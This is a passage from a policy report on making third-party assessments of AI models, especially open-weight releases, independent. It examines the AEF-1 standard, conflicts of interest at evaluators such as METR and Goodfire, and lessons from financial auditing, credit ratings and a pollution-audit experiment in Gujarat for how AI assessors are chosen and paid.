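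Excluding everyone with a financial tie to the AI industry would leave very few assessors. Suppose 100 people can judge whether fine-tuning would restore a model's knowledge of dangerous biology. If 60 of them work for AI companies, 15 left one in the past two years and 10 depend on donors with AI shares, only 15 remain, and a nine-member panel would need most of them. Those 15 might also be unrepresentative, since people who have avoided the industry may well think worse of it. A strict rule about financial ties can therefore make a panel's beliefs less varied. The panel would lose less expertise if conflicted experts could give evidence and answer questions but not vote.

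Dependence on future access is harder to see than a financial interest. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines an evaluation as independent only if evaluators can reach and publish their conclusions without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computing power, data and access to models. In the 12 African evaluation projects and three joint tests by government AI institutes that the paper examined, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the infrastructure never had more than partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the paper counts the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. But it also cites earlier work on researchers who rely on companies and avoid findings that might jeopardize their access, even though nobody has censored them.

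This pressure is stronger for closed models than for open ones. An assessor needs no permission to test published weights, but a closed-model company can respond to a harsh report by refusing access to its next model. An assessor that works on both kinds therefore has more reason to stay on good terms with closed-model companies than with open-model ones, even if it takes no money from either.

The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, offers some evidence of how strong the pressure is. It is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. So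 an assessor that depends on a company's cooperation can still disagree with it in public. However, readers could not easily check who was right. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, although METR was free to disclose this and to publish its main conclusions about risk.

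These remedies are least suited to ties of shared ideology. A rule that excluded everyone with a firm view on AI risk would exclude most people who have studied it. A panel could reasonably recuse a member from assessing a model if that member has already said publicly whether it should be released, and could ask members to list their past positions.

### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, turns some of these remedies into a standard for AI evaluations. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, publishes it. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), the Forum's founding members include METR, the research institute RAND, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the AI testing laboratory Transluce, and the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard. The reference list of *Key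 Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) dates version 1 to 4 December 2025.

Adan and colleagues summarise the general conditions, and the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman quotes or describes the clauses on independence in Bak-Coleman (2026), *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*:

- Access: evaluators can at least put open-ended queries to the model, and ideally can examine its internal workings.
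- Resources: evaluators have enough time and computing power to explore and repeat their tests.
- Autonomy: evaluators control the scope, the methods and the way they present the results.
- Section 2.2: the company that provides the system has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Section 2.4: the evaluator clearly discloses potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation.
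- Section 2.4(3): the evaluator discloses equity ties, including any stake that a competitor of the assessed company holds in the evaluator.
- Section 2.4(5): the evaluator states whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the provider or its direct competitors.

AEF-1 bars the assessed company from controlling the assessor but handles most other conflicts through disclosure. Disclosure keeps scarce experts available, but it leaves readers to decide how much a tie matters. It also doesn't help a developer that reads about the tie only after the assessor has rejected its model.

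The AI Evaluator Forum later published stronger conditions for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September signed by more than 100 people, says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings. The letter also calls for protection against retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues after an unflattering report. These protections directly address the fear of losing work, but so far they are requests to companies and cannot be enforced.

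### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argued that the Forum's members are too closely tied to the industry to oversee it, because billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that pay for evaluators, and staff move among all three. One of his examples is Page Hedley, the chief executive of Guidelight, who previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and worked at Longview Philanthropy. Longview is linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Some of the movement's main donors give heavily to work on catastrophic risks from AI.

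He compares this arrangement to oil companies funding an environmental inspector through a charity. The comparison is only partly fair, because many of the donors he has in mind pay for research that warns about AI, whereas an oil company would presumably want reassurance. But that difference will do little to reassure open-weight developers, because a donor who fears powerful AI may want more models refused, and a donor who owns shares in a closed-model company may profit when they are. These motives would conflict in an assessment of the closed company itself, but both favour refusing an open competitor's model.

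People involved in the Forum pointed Bak-Coleman to AEF-1. This is the only reply he describes, and it led him to write a more detailed attack on 3 December. In it, he imagines a man who gives his sister his shares in an AI company, leaves the company, and starts an evaluation group with money from their father's charity. The father has also invested in the company. While the man is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman writes that no question on AEF-1's checklist would specifically catch any of this.

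The general duty in section 2.4 would still require an evaluator to report these ties. But a less honest evaluator could leave them out, answer every question on the checklist truthfully, and still give a false impression, and a suspicious developer can verify only the checklist answers.

His strongest objection is that the employment question covers only people who hold both jobs at once. The journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. He gives three examples of what the question in AEF-1 misses:

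- During METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, yet the answer to the question about simultaneous employment was "No".
- Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk of AI persuasion and is listed as a contributor to its report on GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce study that evaluated GPT-4o.
- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR, then worked on a METR report that evaluated OpenAI among others. The report's AEF-1 checklist did not mention his earlier job.

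The job talks are the most serious of these, because the incentive existed during the assessment. But "No" was the correct answer to the checklist's question, and Bak-Coleman's source for the talks is the disclosures section of METR's own report. METR seems to have disclosed more than the checklist required, which is to its credit and suggests that the checklist asked too little. Bak-Coleman cites Hewitt's website and OpenAI's report for Hewitt's case, and a post on Cunningham's website for Cunningham's. These pages establish the career moves but do not show that either man's work was biased. A question about the past four years and any current job talks would have covered all three cases without removing anyone from an evaluation.

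Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not expressly bar a competitor from controlling an evaluator, is too lenient about family and friends, cannot stop companies from using future access to pressure evaluators, and lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. A longer checklist could fix the rules on family and donors. Disclosure would not resolve the problem of future access, because every evaluator hopes to be invited back.

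### The dispute over METR

*Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives regard existing safety groups as too close to the leading companies. METR has attracted more of this criticism than most evaluators. Critics have singled out people at METR for ties to those companies and to effective altruism. One of the lead outside investigators of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

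METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier laboratories and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. That addresses the formal position but leaves open whether he was already discussing the seat during the investigation. Bak-Coleman found the same gap in AEF-1's employment question. AEF-1 does mention shares held directly by a spouse, but that does not cover a board seat.

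METR commits to reducing conflicts of interest where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports. Under the policy that Bak-Coleman quotes, staff write down the details of a potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. This is a good test because credible neutrality depends on appearances. However, METR's own staff apply it, and they may imagine an outsider who knows and respects them, while a reasonable open-weight developer may see a group of former colleagues judging its model. It would be better to ask the developer, provided that it had to give reasons and could not veto assessors just for being strict.

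According to Curi, AI companies and safety officials reply that AI research has always been a small community and that people from frontier laboratories are well suited to evaluating models. This is convenient for the companies, but largely true. It is a better argument for hiring these people as testers than for giving them the final vote.

### Whether disclosure reduces bias

Disclosure works only if readers discount a conflicted expert's advice by about the right amount, and if the expert doesn't become more biased after disclosing. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested both assumptions in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Students estimated the value of jars of coins they saw briefly from a distance, and earned more for accurate estimates. Advisers who had examined the jars more closely suggested a value to them. Some advisers earned more when the student's estimate was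 accurate, and others when it was high.

The advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret and $24 if the students knew about it. Students who knew discounted the advice more, but not by enough to cancel the extra exaggeration. They estimated about $18 on average, compared with about $17 among students who didn't know, and they earned less. Some advisers may have felt that a warning entitled them to exaggerate, while others may have raised their figures because they expected students to discount them.

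In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers again found that disclosure led advisers to give more biased advice and that people didn't discount it enough. People did better when they saw biased and unbiased advice side by side. This supports the Forum's recommendation that companies use several evaluators and let them report their disagreements, as long as the evaluators don't all have the same ties.

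Experts also struggle to use disclosures. *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (Leslie John, George Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial at a medical journal in which 838 reviewers rated 1,480 manuscripts. Seeing the manuscript authors' conflict disclosures made no detectable difference to the reviewers' ratings. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues, 2012) found the opposite problem among 269 doctors who read summaries of invented drug trials. The odds that a doctor would prescribe the drug were about half as high when a company had funded the trial as when a public agency had, and doctors marked down rigorous company trials as well as weak ones.

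Disclosure rules can do more good before a conflict of interest arises than after. In Sah and Loewenstein's *Nothing to Declare* (2014), advisers could choose whether to accept a conflict, and more of them avoided it when they would have to disclose it. An assessor can likewise turn down a consulting contract to avoid having to disclose it, but it can't easily avoid depending on a developer for access to the next model.

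Disclosure is less likely to make an AI assessor exaggerate than a student giving advice about the jar, because the assessor has a reputation to protect and publishes its reasoning. But the assessor's bias is probably harder to discount. The students who received the advice knew that their advisers wanted a high number. If an assessor owns shares in a competitor and hopes for a job at the developer, readers may not even know the direction of the bias.

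### Stricter rules for auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes tougher rules. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving between industry and auditing in either direction. Lead auditors could not hold direct equity in the companies they audit. Standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. The proposal would also limit an auditor's dependence on a single client and create public registers.

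At least three of the later paper's authors, Conrad Stosz, Charles Foster and George Balston, had worked on AEF-1 a month earlier. Its authors did not necessarily endorse all of the paper, but the two documents are compatible. AEF-1 sets a minimum for current evaluations, while the paper describes a mature profession that does not exist yet. AEF-1 would leave a developer poorly protected if a government adopted it unchanged as the rule for a body that can block a release.

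The limit on dependence will be difficult to apply while there are few large clients. If no company could supply more than 15% of an auditor's income, the auditor would need at least seven clients, and fewer frontier companies than that may be willing to hire it. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* proposes a looser rule, under which no single funder should be indispensable to an evaluator, and also says that AI companies should hold no seats on the evaluator's board. *Audit Cards* (2025) offers a template for evaluation reports that covers conflicts of interest, pay incentives and how the evaluator was chosen. Using the template would cost little and disqualify no experts, though it would have the usual weaknesses of disclosure.

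A cooling-off period before assessors can join a company should probably take priority over one before former company employees can become assessors. It weakens assessors' incentive to favor a possible future employer in their decisions, and it doesn't exclude people with recent industry knowledge. Its main drawback is that it makes assessors harder to recruit, which a government could offset by paying them part of their salary while they wait.

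### When the tie is to a competitor

All these rules mainly concern the company under assessment. An open-weight developer may have more to fear from closed-model competitors, which lose customers when a free model of similar quality appears. According to Curi, Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese laboratories review each other's models. Under that plan, a closed-model company reviewing an open competitor would gain directly from finding the competitor's model too dangerous to publish.

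Goodfire is a real but less extreme case. The company, which studies the internal workings of AI models, raised money in April 2025 from investors including Anthropic. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman points out that the public announcements establish both facts but not whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. It is also uncertain whether Anthropic still holds its stake. Nothing in the announcements suggests that Goodfire has treated OpenAI unfairly.

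The rules would treat this arrangement differently:

| Rule | Effect, if Anthropic still owns a stake in Goodfire |
|---|---|
| AEF-1, section 2.2 | No bar, because the clause covers control by the assessed company, OpenAI |
| AEF-1, section 2.4(3) | Goodfire must disclose the stake |
| The Forum's September letter | Unclear, because companies should not own an evaluator but a small stake may not count as ownership |
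| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Goodfire must disclose the stake, but the equity ban covers lead auditors' own shares |
| US heart associations' rule for guideline panels | A person with a comparable tie could discuss the matter but not vote |

The rule in the last row comes from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology. As Bak-Coleman explains, they treat a panellist's tie to a company as relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with one under discussion. An assessor of open weights could adopt this rule, but it would be much stricter for general-purpose AI than it is in medicine. A cardiologist with a tie to a company that makes only stents can still vote on cholesterol drugs. A new open model that writes code, answers questions and runs agents competes with the products of nearly every large AI company, so an expert with a tie to any of them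 would have a conflict in almost every case.

Designers could make the rule more manageable by treating strong and weak ties differently. An assessor who works for a competitor, is discussing a job with one or owns a substantial number of its shares would not be allowed to vote, while an assessor with weaker ties would only have to disclose them. Designers should also define competitors as those who would gain or lose from the decision, because a cloud company that rents out computers to run open models may profit from an approval without making any model itself.

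The Goodfire case also suggests that a developer should be able to waive an assessor's ties to its competitors. OpenAI chose an assessor in which its competitor had invested, presumably knowing about the investment. It can reasonably accept that risk, because it would be the main victim if Goodfire were too harsh. An open-weight developer facing a compulsory assessment should have the same choice, so it must learn about ties to competitors before the assessment starts and be able to object. It should not be able to waive an assessor's ties to the developer itself, because the public would bear the harm if that assessor were too lenient.

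## Who pays and chooses the assessor: lessons from financial auditing

An assessor with no shares, past jobs or job offers in the industry still needs an income. A developer that can choose its assessor can bias the result without bribing anyone. Companies have long hired their own financial auditors, so this problem has a longer history in accounting than in AI. The best experiment on this conflict of interest comes from pollution control.

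### How a paying client can bias an honest assessor

Suppose three honest assessors, each assuming a different attacker budget, would rate the same model's added risk at 2, 4 and 7, where the release threshold is 5. A developer that knows their methods will hire the one who would rate it 2. The public then sees only the lowest estimate, even though nobody has lied, and assessors learn that cautious methods lose contracts.

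Loyalty can have a similar effect. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

An assessor can have a strong financial incentive to be lenient. In an invented example, an assessor makes a profit of $100,000 a year from one developer and hopes to keep it as a client for five years, so the client is worth $500,000. If the assessor writes a strict report, it has a 60% chance of losing the client, for an expected cost of $300,000. If it writes a lenient report, it has a 2% chance of being exposed and losing $5 million in fines and business, for an expected cost of $100,000. The table shows how these costs change under other arrangements.

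| Arrangement | Expected cost of a strict report | Expected cost of a lenient report |
|---|---|---|
| The developer hires the assessor | $300,000 | $100,000 |
| The assessor also earns $200,000 a year from consulting for the developer | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| No consulting, but better checks raise the chance of exposure to 10% | $300,000 | $500,000 |
| Both consulting and better checks | $900,000 | $500,000 |
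| An outside body assigns the assessor, and the developer cannot dismiss it | $0 | $100,000 |

With no reforms, an assessor is $200,000 better off being lenient, even though being exposed would cost it ten times what the developer's business is worth. Better checks reverse this unless the assessor also sells the developer enough consulting. Taking away the developer's power to dismiss the assessor removes the advantage of leniency even when checks are weak.

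Assessors also care about honesty and about the harm a dangerous model could do, and few would ever do this calculation. They are more likely to give a good client the benefit of the doubt on several small questions. The incentive may also be stronger for one partner than for the whole firm, because a partner whose bonus depends on a single large client gains most from keeping it, while everyone at the firm shares the damage from a scandal.

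### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Arthur Andersen was one of the world's five largest accounting firms when its client Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001. Enron had hidden large debts in off-the-books partnerships. In 2000 it had paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, write that Andersen looked the other way when signs of fraud appeared because it did not want to upset a valuable client. Thousands of people lost their jobs and pensions. The risk of ruin had not been enough to keep Andersen strict, and it collapsed too after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

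One scandal cannot show how often auditors go easy on clients, but this one persuaded Congress to pass the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002. Its main reforms to auditing were:

- Oversight: a new nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), registers audit firms, sets standards, inspects audits and punishes violations.
- Partner rotation: the partner who leads a company's audit must hand it over after five years, although the firm can keep the client.
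- Limits on consulting: a firm cannot sell an audit client certain other services, such as bookkeeping or the design of financial systems.
- Selection: a committee of the company's independent directors, and not its managers, hires the auditor.

The Act therefore made exposure more likely and reduced what an auditor could earn from a friendly client. But the company still chooses and pays its auditor. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, testified in favour of mandatory auditor rotation, but Congress did not adopt it. In 2013 the researchers knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

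It is hard to tell how well the reforms worked, because the Act covered nearly all listed companies at about the same time, leaving no obvious comparison group. Audit quality is also hard to observe. In an earlier draft of their paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012) called the evidence on audit quality unconvincing, because researchers count an audit as bad only if the SEC later decides to investigate.

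The PCAOB's inspections offer more direct evidence. The PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget* reports that preliminary results for 2024 and 2025 showed fewer deficient audits at the large global networks and the other firms it inspects every year. This is encouraging, but the improvement came more than twenty years after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and followed a period of rising deficiency rates. It may reflect recent pressure from inspectors, and it provides almost no evidence about the effects of partner rotation or the limits on consulting. The statement also uses the improvement to argue for a smaller PCAOB budget, which suggests that an overseer may lose funding if it succeeds.

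### The PCAOB in 2026

The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory charge on public companies and on brokers and dealers, and does not depend on fees that it negotiates with audit firms. The charge, which funds the PCAOB but not the audits themselves, will raise $306.0 million in 2026, of which public companies will pay $280.3 million, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*.

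This arrangement protects the PCAOB from the firms it inspects but not from the government. The SEC approves its budget and appoints its board. For 2026 the budget fell by 9.4% to $362.1 million, and the chair's pay by 52% to about $323,000. Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* reports that the SEC also removed four of the five board members. Members serve staggered terms, which should prevent anyone from replacing the whole board at once, but these offer little protection if the SEC can dismiss members early. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor who, according to Parker Poe, held several leadership roles at the accounting firm, which the PCAOB inspects.

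The new board's record is mixed so far. In April Logothetis said inspectors should use audit firms' internal assessments to find risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He thought this could let the PCAOB inspect more audits, though it would also make inspectors rely more on the firms they inspect. In August the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026). In November it stripped 97 audit firms of their registration, which O'Bannon's *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration* (2026) describes as the largest mass revocation in its history. A firm can lose its registration for failing to file reports or pay fees, so the revocations alone are not evidence that the PCAOB is catching bad audits. That month the PCAOB also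 divided its enforcement staff into five specialist units, including one for global networks and one for international cases, according to Bramwell's *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (2026).

Brundage and colleagues want a similar nonprofit "auditor of auditors" for AI. It could revoke an assessor's accreditation, and the government would have to approve its standards. An open-weight developer should ask who could dismiss the nonprofit's board. If a new administration could replace most of the members within a year, the threshold for releasing models could change without new evidence about them.

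### Credit ratings paid for by the issuer

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Investors use the ratings, but the borrower, or issuer, usually pays for them. Duflo and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Günter Strobl and Han Xia that compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

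Comparing ratings of the same company rules out the possibility that one agency had safer clients. If the issuer-paid agency merely used more lenient methods, its ratings should have been higher by about the same amount for every company. But the companies with more business to offer weren't chosen at random, and they may have differed in other ways that the agencies judged differently.

Regulators have tried to weaken the incentive to give favorable ratings by changing when the issuer pays. In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement under which rating agencies would be paid upfront. An agency that already has its fee cannot lose it by giving a low rating. It can still lose the next contract, so upfront payment helps most with clients who won't return. An AI assessor that works directly for a developer should at least get its whole fee before it reports.

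### The Gujarat pollution-audit experiment

Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a much larger change in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year and sent the regulator a report. The rules already looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its licence.

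The regulator, the auditors and the plants told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

The sample was all 473 plants that needed these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly put 233 of them into a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

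- Random assignment: the researchers chose each plant's auditor by lot, and the plant had to accept it.
- Central payment: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to cover a proper audit and a modest profit.
- Back-checks: staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- Pay for accuracy: in the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate received 35,000.

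The researchers also back-checked some plants in the old system without warning the auditors. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For soot and other airborne particles, they reported that 7% of plants broke the limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. They put 73% of plants just under the limit, while the back-checks put 19% there. If plants had really cut their pollution just enough to comply, the back-checks would have shown a similar cluster, so the auditors were almost certainly making up numbers.

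The reform cut false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still placed 39% of plants just under the limit for particles, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants covered by the reform, so it is unlikely that the reform worked only by attracting more honest firms.

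Pollution also fell at the reformed plants, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, presumably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for them. In a report for one of the study's funders, Duflo and colleagues write that organic pollution in waste water, for example, averaged about 300 milligrams per litre at plants in the old system and 150 at reformed ones.

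The experiment cannot show which part of the reform mattered, because every reformed plant got the whole package. The researchers thought the sample was too small to test the parts separately. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could secretly pay an auditor it had not chosen, unless back-checks made lying risky. With back-checks alone, auditors would still want a reputation for leniency so that plants would rehire them. Random assignment would not help much if the fee didn't cover the cost of taking measurements.

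The evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped is weaker. Reported pollution at the reformed plants had been falling, but it jumped when the bonus began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus made the reports more accurate. The researchers did not randomize when the bonus began, so another change at the same time may have caused the jump.

In a related experiment, the researchers arranged for government inspectors to visit some plants more than twice as often as usual. Preliminary results in the report for the funder show that the inspectors found more violations, but costly penalties did not increase significantly and pollution did not fall significantly. More testing of AI models may similarly achieve little if developers face no consequences for bad results.

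### How far Gujarat's reforms would work for AI

*Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, from J-PAL, a research centre that Duflo co-founded, suggests that reforms adapted to other audit markets would probably produce similar results. In their own paper, the researchers are more cautious and say that the findings may not apply to other sectors. Conditions in Gujarat were also unusually favourable, with much more agreement than exists among AI companies. According to 3ie, which commissioned the funder's report, courts already supervised pollution control there, and industry and the auditors broadly agreed that the old system had failed.

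Back-checks would be less informative in AI than in pollution auditing. Two people who sample the same chimney should get nearly the same reading, which measures the pollution directly. A second AI assessor could confirm a model's test score, but not what the score implies about real harm. Back-checks would still catch careless or invented results, and could reveal when two assessors disagree because of their assumptions. Paying for accuracy is more dangerous, because if the assessor's bonus depended on matching the back-checker, both would have a reason to give conventional answers.

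When auditors in Gujarat made errors, they nearly always favored the plants, because the plants were paying them. Open-weight developers fear the opposite error, that an assessor will refuse a harmless model. If back-checkers examined only approved models, assessors would learn that refusal was the safe choice. An AI scheme should therefore back-check refusals as often as approvals, which means giving a second assessor confidential access to unpublished weights.

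Random assignment needs enough assessors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the study's first year. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI, mostly in a handful of organisations. Excluding assessors with ties to the developer or its competitors might leave only two or three for a biology assessment. Choosing randomly among three is still better than letting the developer choose, if all three are competent.

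Frequent reassignment would also waste knowledge, since an assessor may need months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest in their 2012 draft that financial auditors could keep an assigned client for about five years, unless a regulator found their work grossly inadequate. An AI assessor could do the same, as long as neither side could end the relationship early just because it disliked a report.

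### Ways to pay for AI assessments

Most current proposals for private verification of AI developers would repeat the old Gujarat arrangement. Institute for Law and AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that the developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them. Brundage and colleagues also see a serious risk of rubber-stamping, but they recommend no particular alternative because there is so little evidence on which one works. The main options are:

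| Payment model | Who pays | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fees | The developer under assessment | It can shop for a lenient assessor |
| Pooled industry fund | AI companies, voluntarily | The largest contributors may influence the choice of assessors |
| Levy | AI companies, by law | Whoever controls the budget can weaken the assessor |
| Public money | Taxpayers | Politicians may cut it or expect a say in the results |
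| Philanthropy | Donors | It is unpredictable, and donors may have interests of their own |
| Insurance | Developers, through premiums | Insurers cannot cover the largest disasters |

Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund to which each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. They estimate that a leading company would contribute $10 million to $50 million. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and would select and pay the assessors, who would have to rotate after a set period. As in the Gujarat reform, companies would fund the assessments without choosing the assessors.

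An open-weight developer might still distrust the fund, because Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to recruit the fund's first members and provide its first money. The Forum is an industry body whose founders mostly sell closed models. If companies can withdraw their contributions, they could also threaten to do so after an unwelcome report. A levy removes that threat because companies cannot stop paying it. But it requires legislation, and the PCAOB's experience shows that a government can still cut the budget and replace the board. A law could make this harder by fixing the levy's rate for several years.

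Public money can support a substantial assessor without making it dependent on the companies it assesses. Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, while CAISI has far less. But a government also has an interest in the result if it wants its national AI industry to grow or buys closed models for its own use.

The Institute for Law and AI prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimated a model's danger would risk its own capital, so it should want an accurate assessment. It would also lose a premium if it turned away a safe developer, so it has some reason not to be too strict. Brundage and colleagues also think payment by insurers deserves particular attention.

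This works best for moderate losses. Suppose a release has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, an expected loss of $10 million. An insurer that would go bankrupt after paying $5 billion has an expected loss of only $500,000, so it would charge far too little for the catastrophe that most concerns the assessor. Koivula and Tlaie also warn that AI risks are global and systemic, and Brundage and colleagues note that some insurers already exclude harm from AI.

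Open weights make insurance harder still. If an insurer cancels the policy on a closed model, the developer can switch the model off, but copies of an open model will remain in use. Someone may cause harm years later with a version that strangers have modified, and a court may struggle to decide whether the original developer is liable. Insurers could reasonably respond by charging a very high premium or refusing cover. If the law required insurance before release, either response could stop a small developer from publishing a harmless model.

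### What an assessment would cost

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in its conclusions. They stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor does | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Tests one system for weeks or a few months and reads some internal documents | Capabilities that only skilled testers can bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
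| 2, moderate | Spends months repeating some of the company's tests and interviewing staff | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Monitors the company for years, with full access to its models | Deception that also corrupts the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Checks hardware and makes unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

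They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as an early goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. Level 3 would also require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit. At the two lower levels, a company could still pay its own auditor, so the audits developers are most likely to undergo first would have the weakest financial safeguards.

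The paper covers closed models and states that only part of it applies to open ones. Much of the expense at higher levels comes from getting secure access to secret weights and checking that the company is running the model it showed the auditor. An assessor of an open model can keep a copy of the exact weights and later check that the developer published the same ones. The assessor also has less need to examine filters and user monitoring, since people who download the model can run it without them.

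An assessment of an open-weight model must also include tests after hostile fine-tuning, which a level 1 audit through an online service might not cover. The savings from cheap access might therefore go towards more tampering tests, leaving the total cost no lower. The $300,000 figure is not a reliable minimum for an open-weight release.

### Who pays when the model is free

If a university group spends $3 million training a model and gives it away, a level 1 assessment at $450,000, the middle of the estimated range, would add 15% to its costs. For a company that spent $1 billion on a closed model, the same fee would add less than 0.05%, and the company could recover the money from subscribers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that small startups unable to afford even a low-level audit might not launch their products.

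A uniform fee would therefore favour closed models even if the assessor were fair. Most small developers could avoid the fee if a cheap initial test showed that their models were far below the threshold. But some small teams will produce capable models, especially by improving a larger company's open model. Their releases can be as dangerous as anyone else's, so it would not make sense to exempt them because they are poor.

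A levy on the revenue of large AI companies would be a better way to pay for assessments. It should include cloud companies that run open models, because they profit from releases that earn the original developer nothing. The amounts are manageable, since a $10 million contribution, the low end of Koivula and Tlaie's estimate for one leading company, would pay for between 16 and 33 level 1 assessments. Closed-model companies would object to paying for a competitor's approval, and some would ask for a say in return. They should not get one, because it would create the same conflict of interest as letting plants in Gujarat choose their auditors.

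Free assessments could attract too many requests, so the fund might limit each developer to one a year or require a deposit that it returns when the work is finished. The fund should also pay for at least one retest. A large company whose model fails can retrain it and pay for another assessment the next month, but a university group that has to find a second $450,000 may have to give up, even if it has fixed the problem.

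## Expert panels: lessons from the FDA's advisory committees

Random assignment and central payment can stop a developer from buying a lenient assessor, but somebody still has to decide whether the test results justify a release. A panel of outside experts could do this. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new drugs, has asked such panels for advice for decades. The members vote in public, so researchers can compare their votes with their financial ties and with the agency's later decisions.

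### How a committee meeting works

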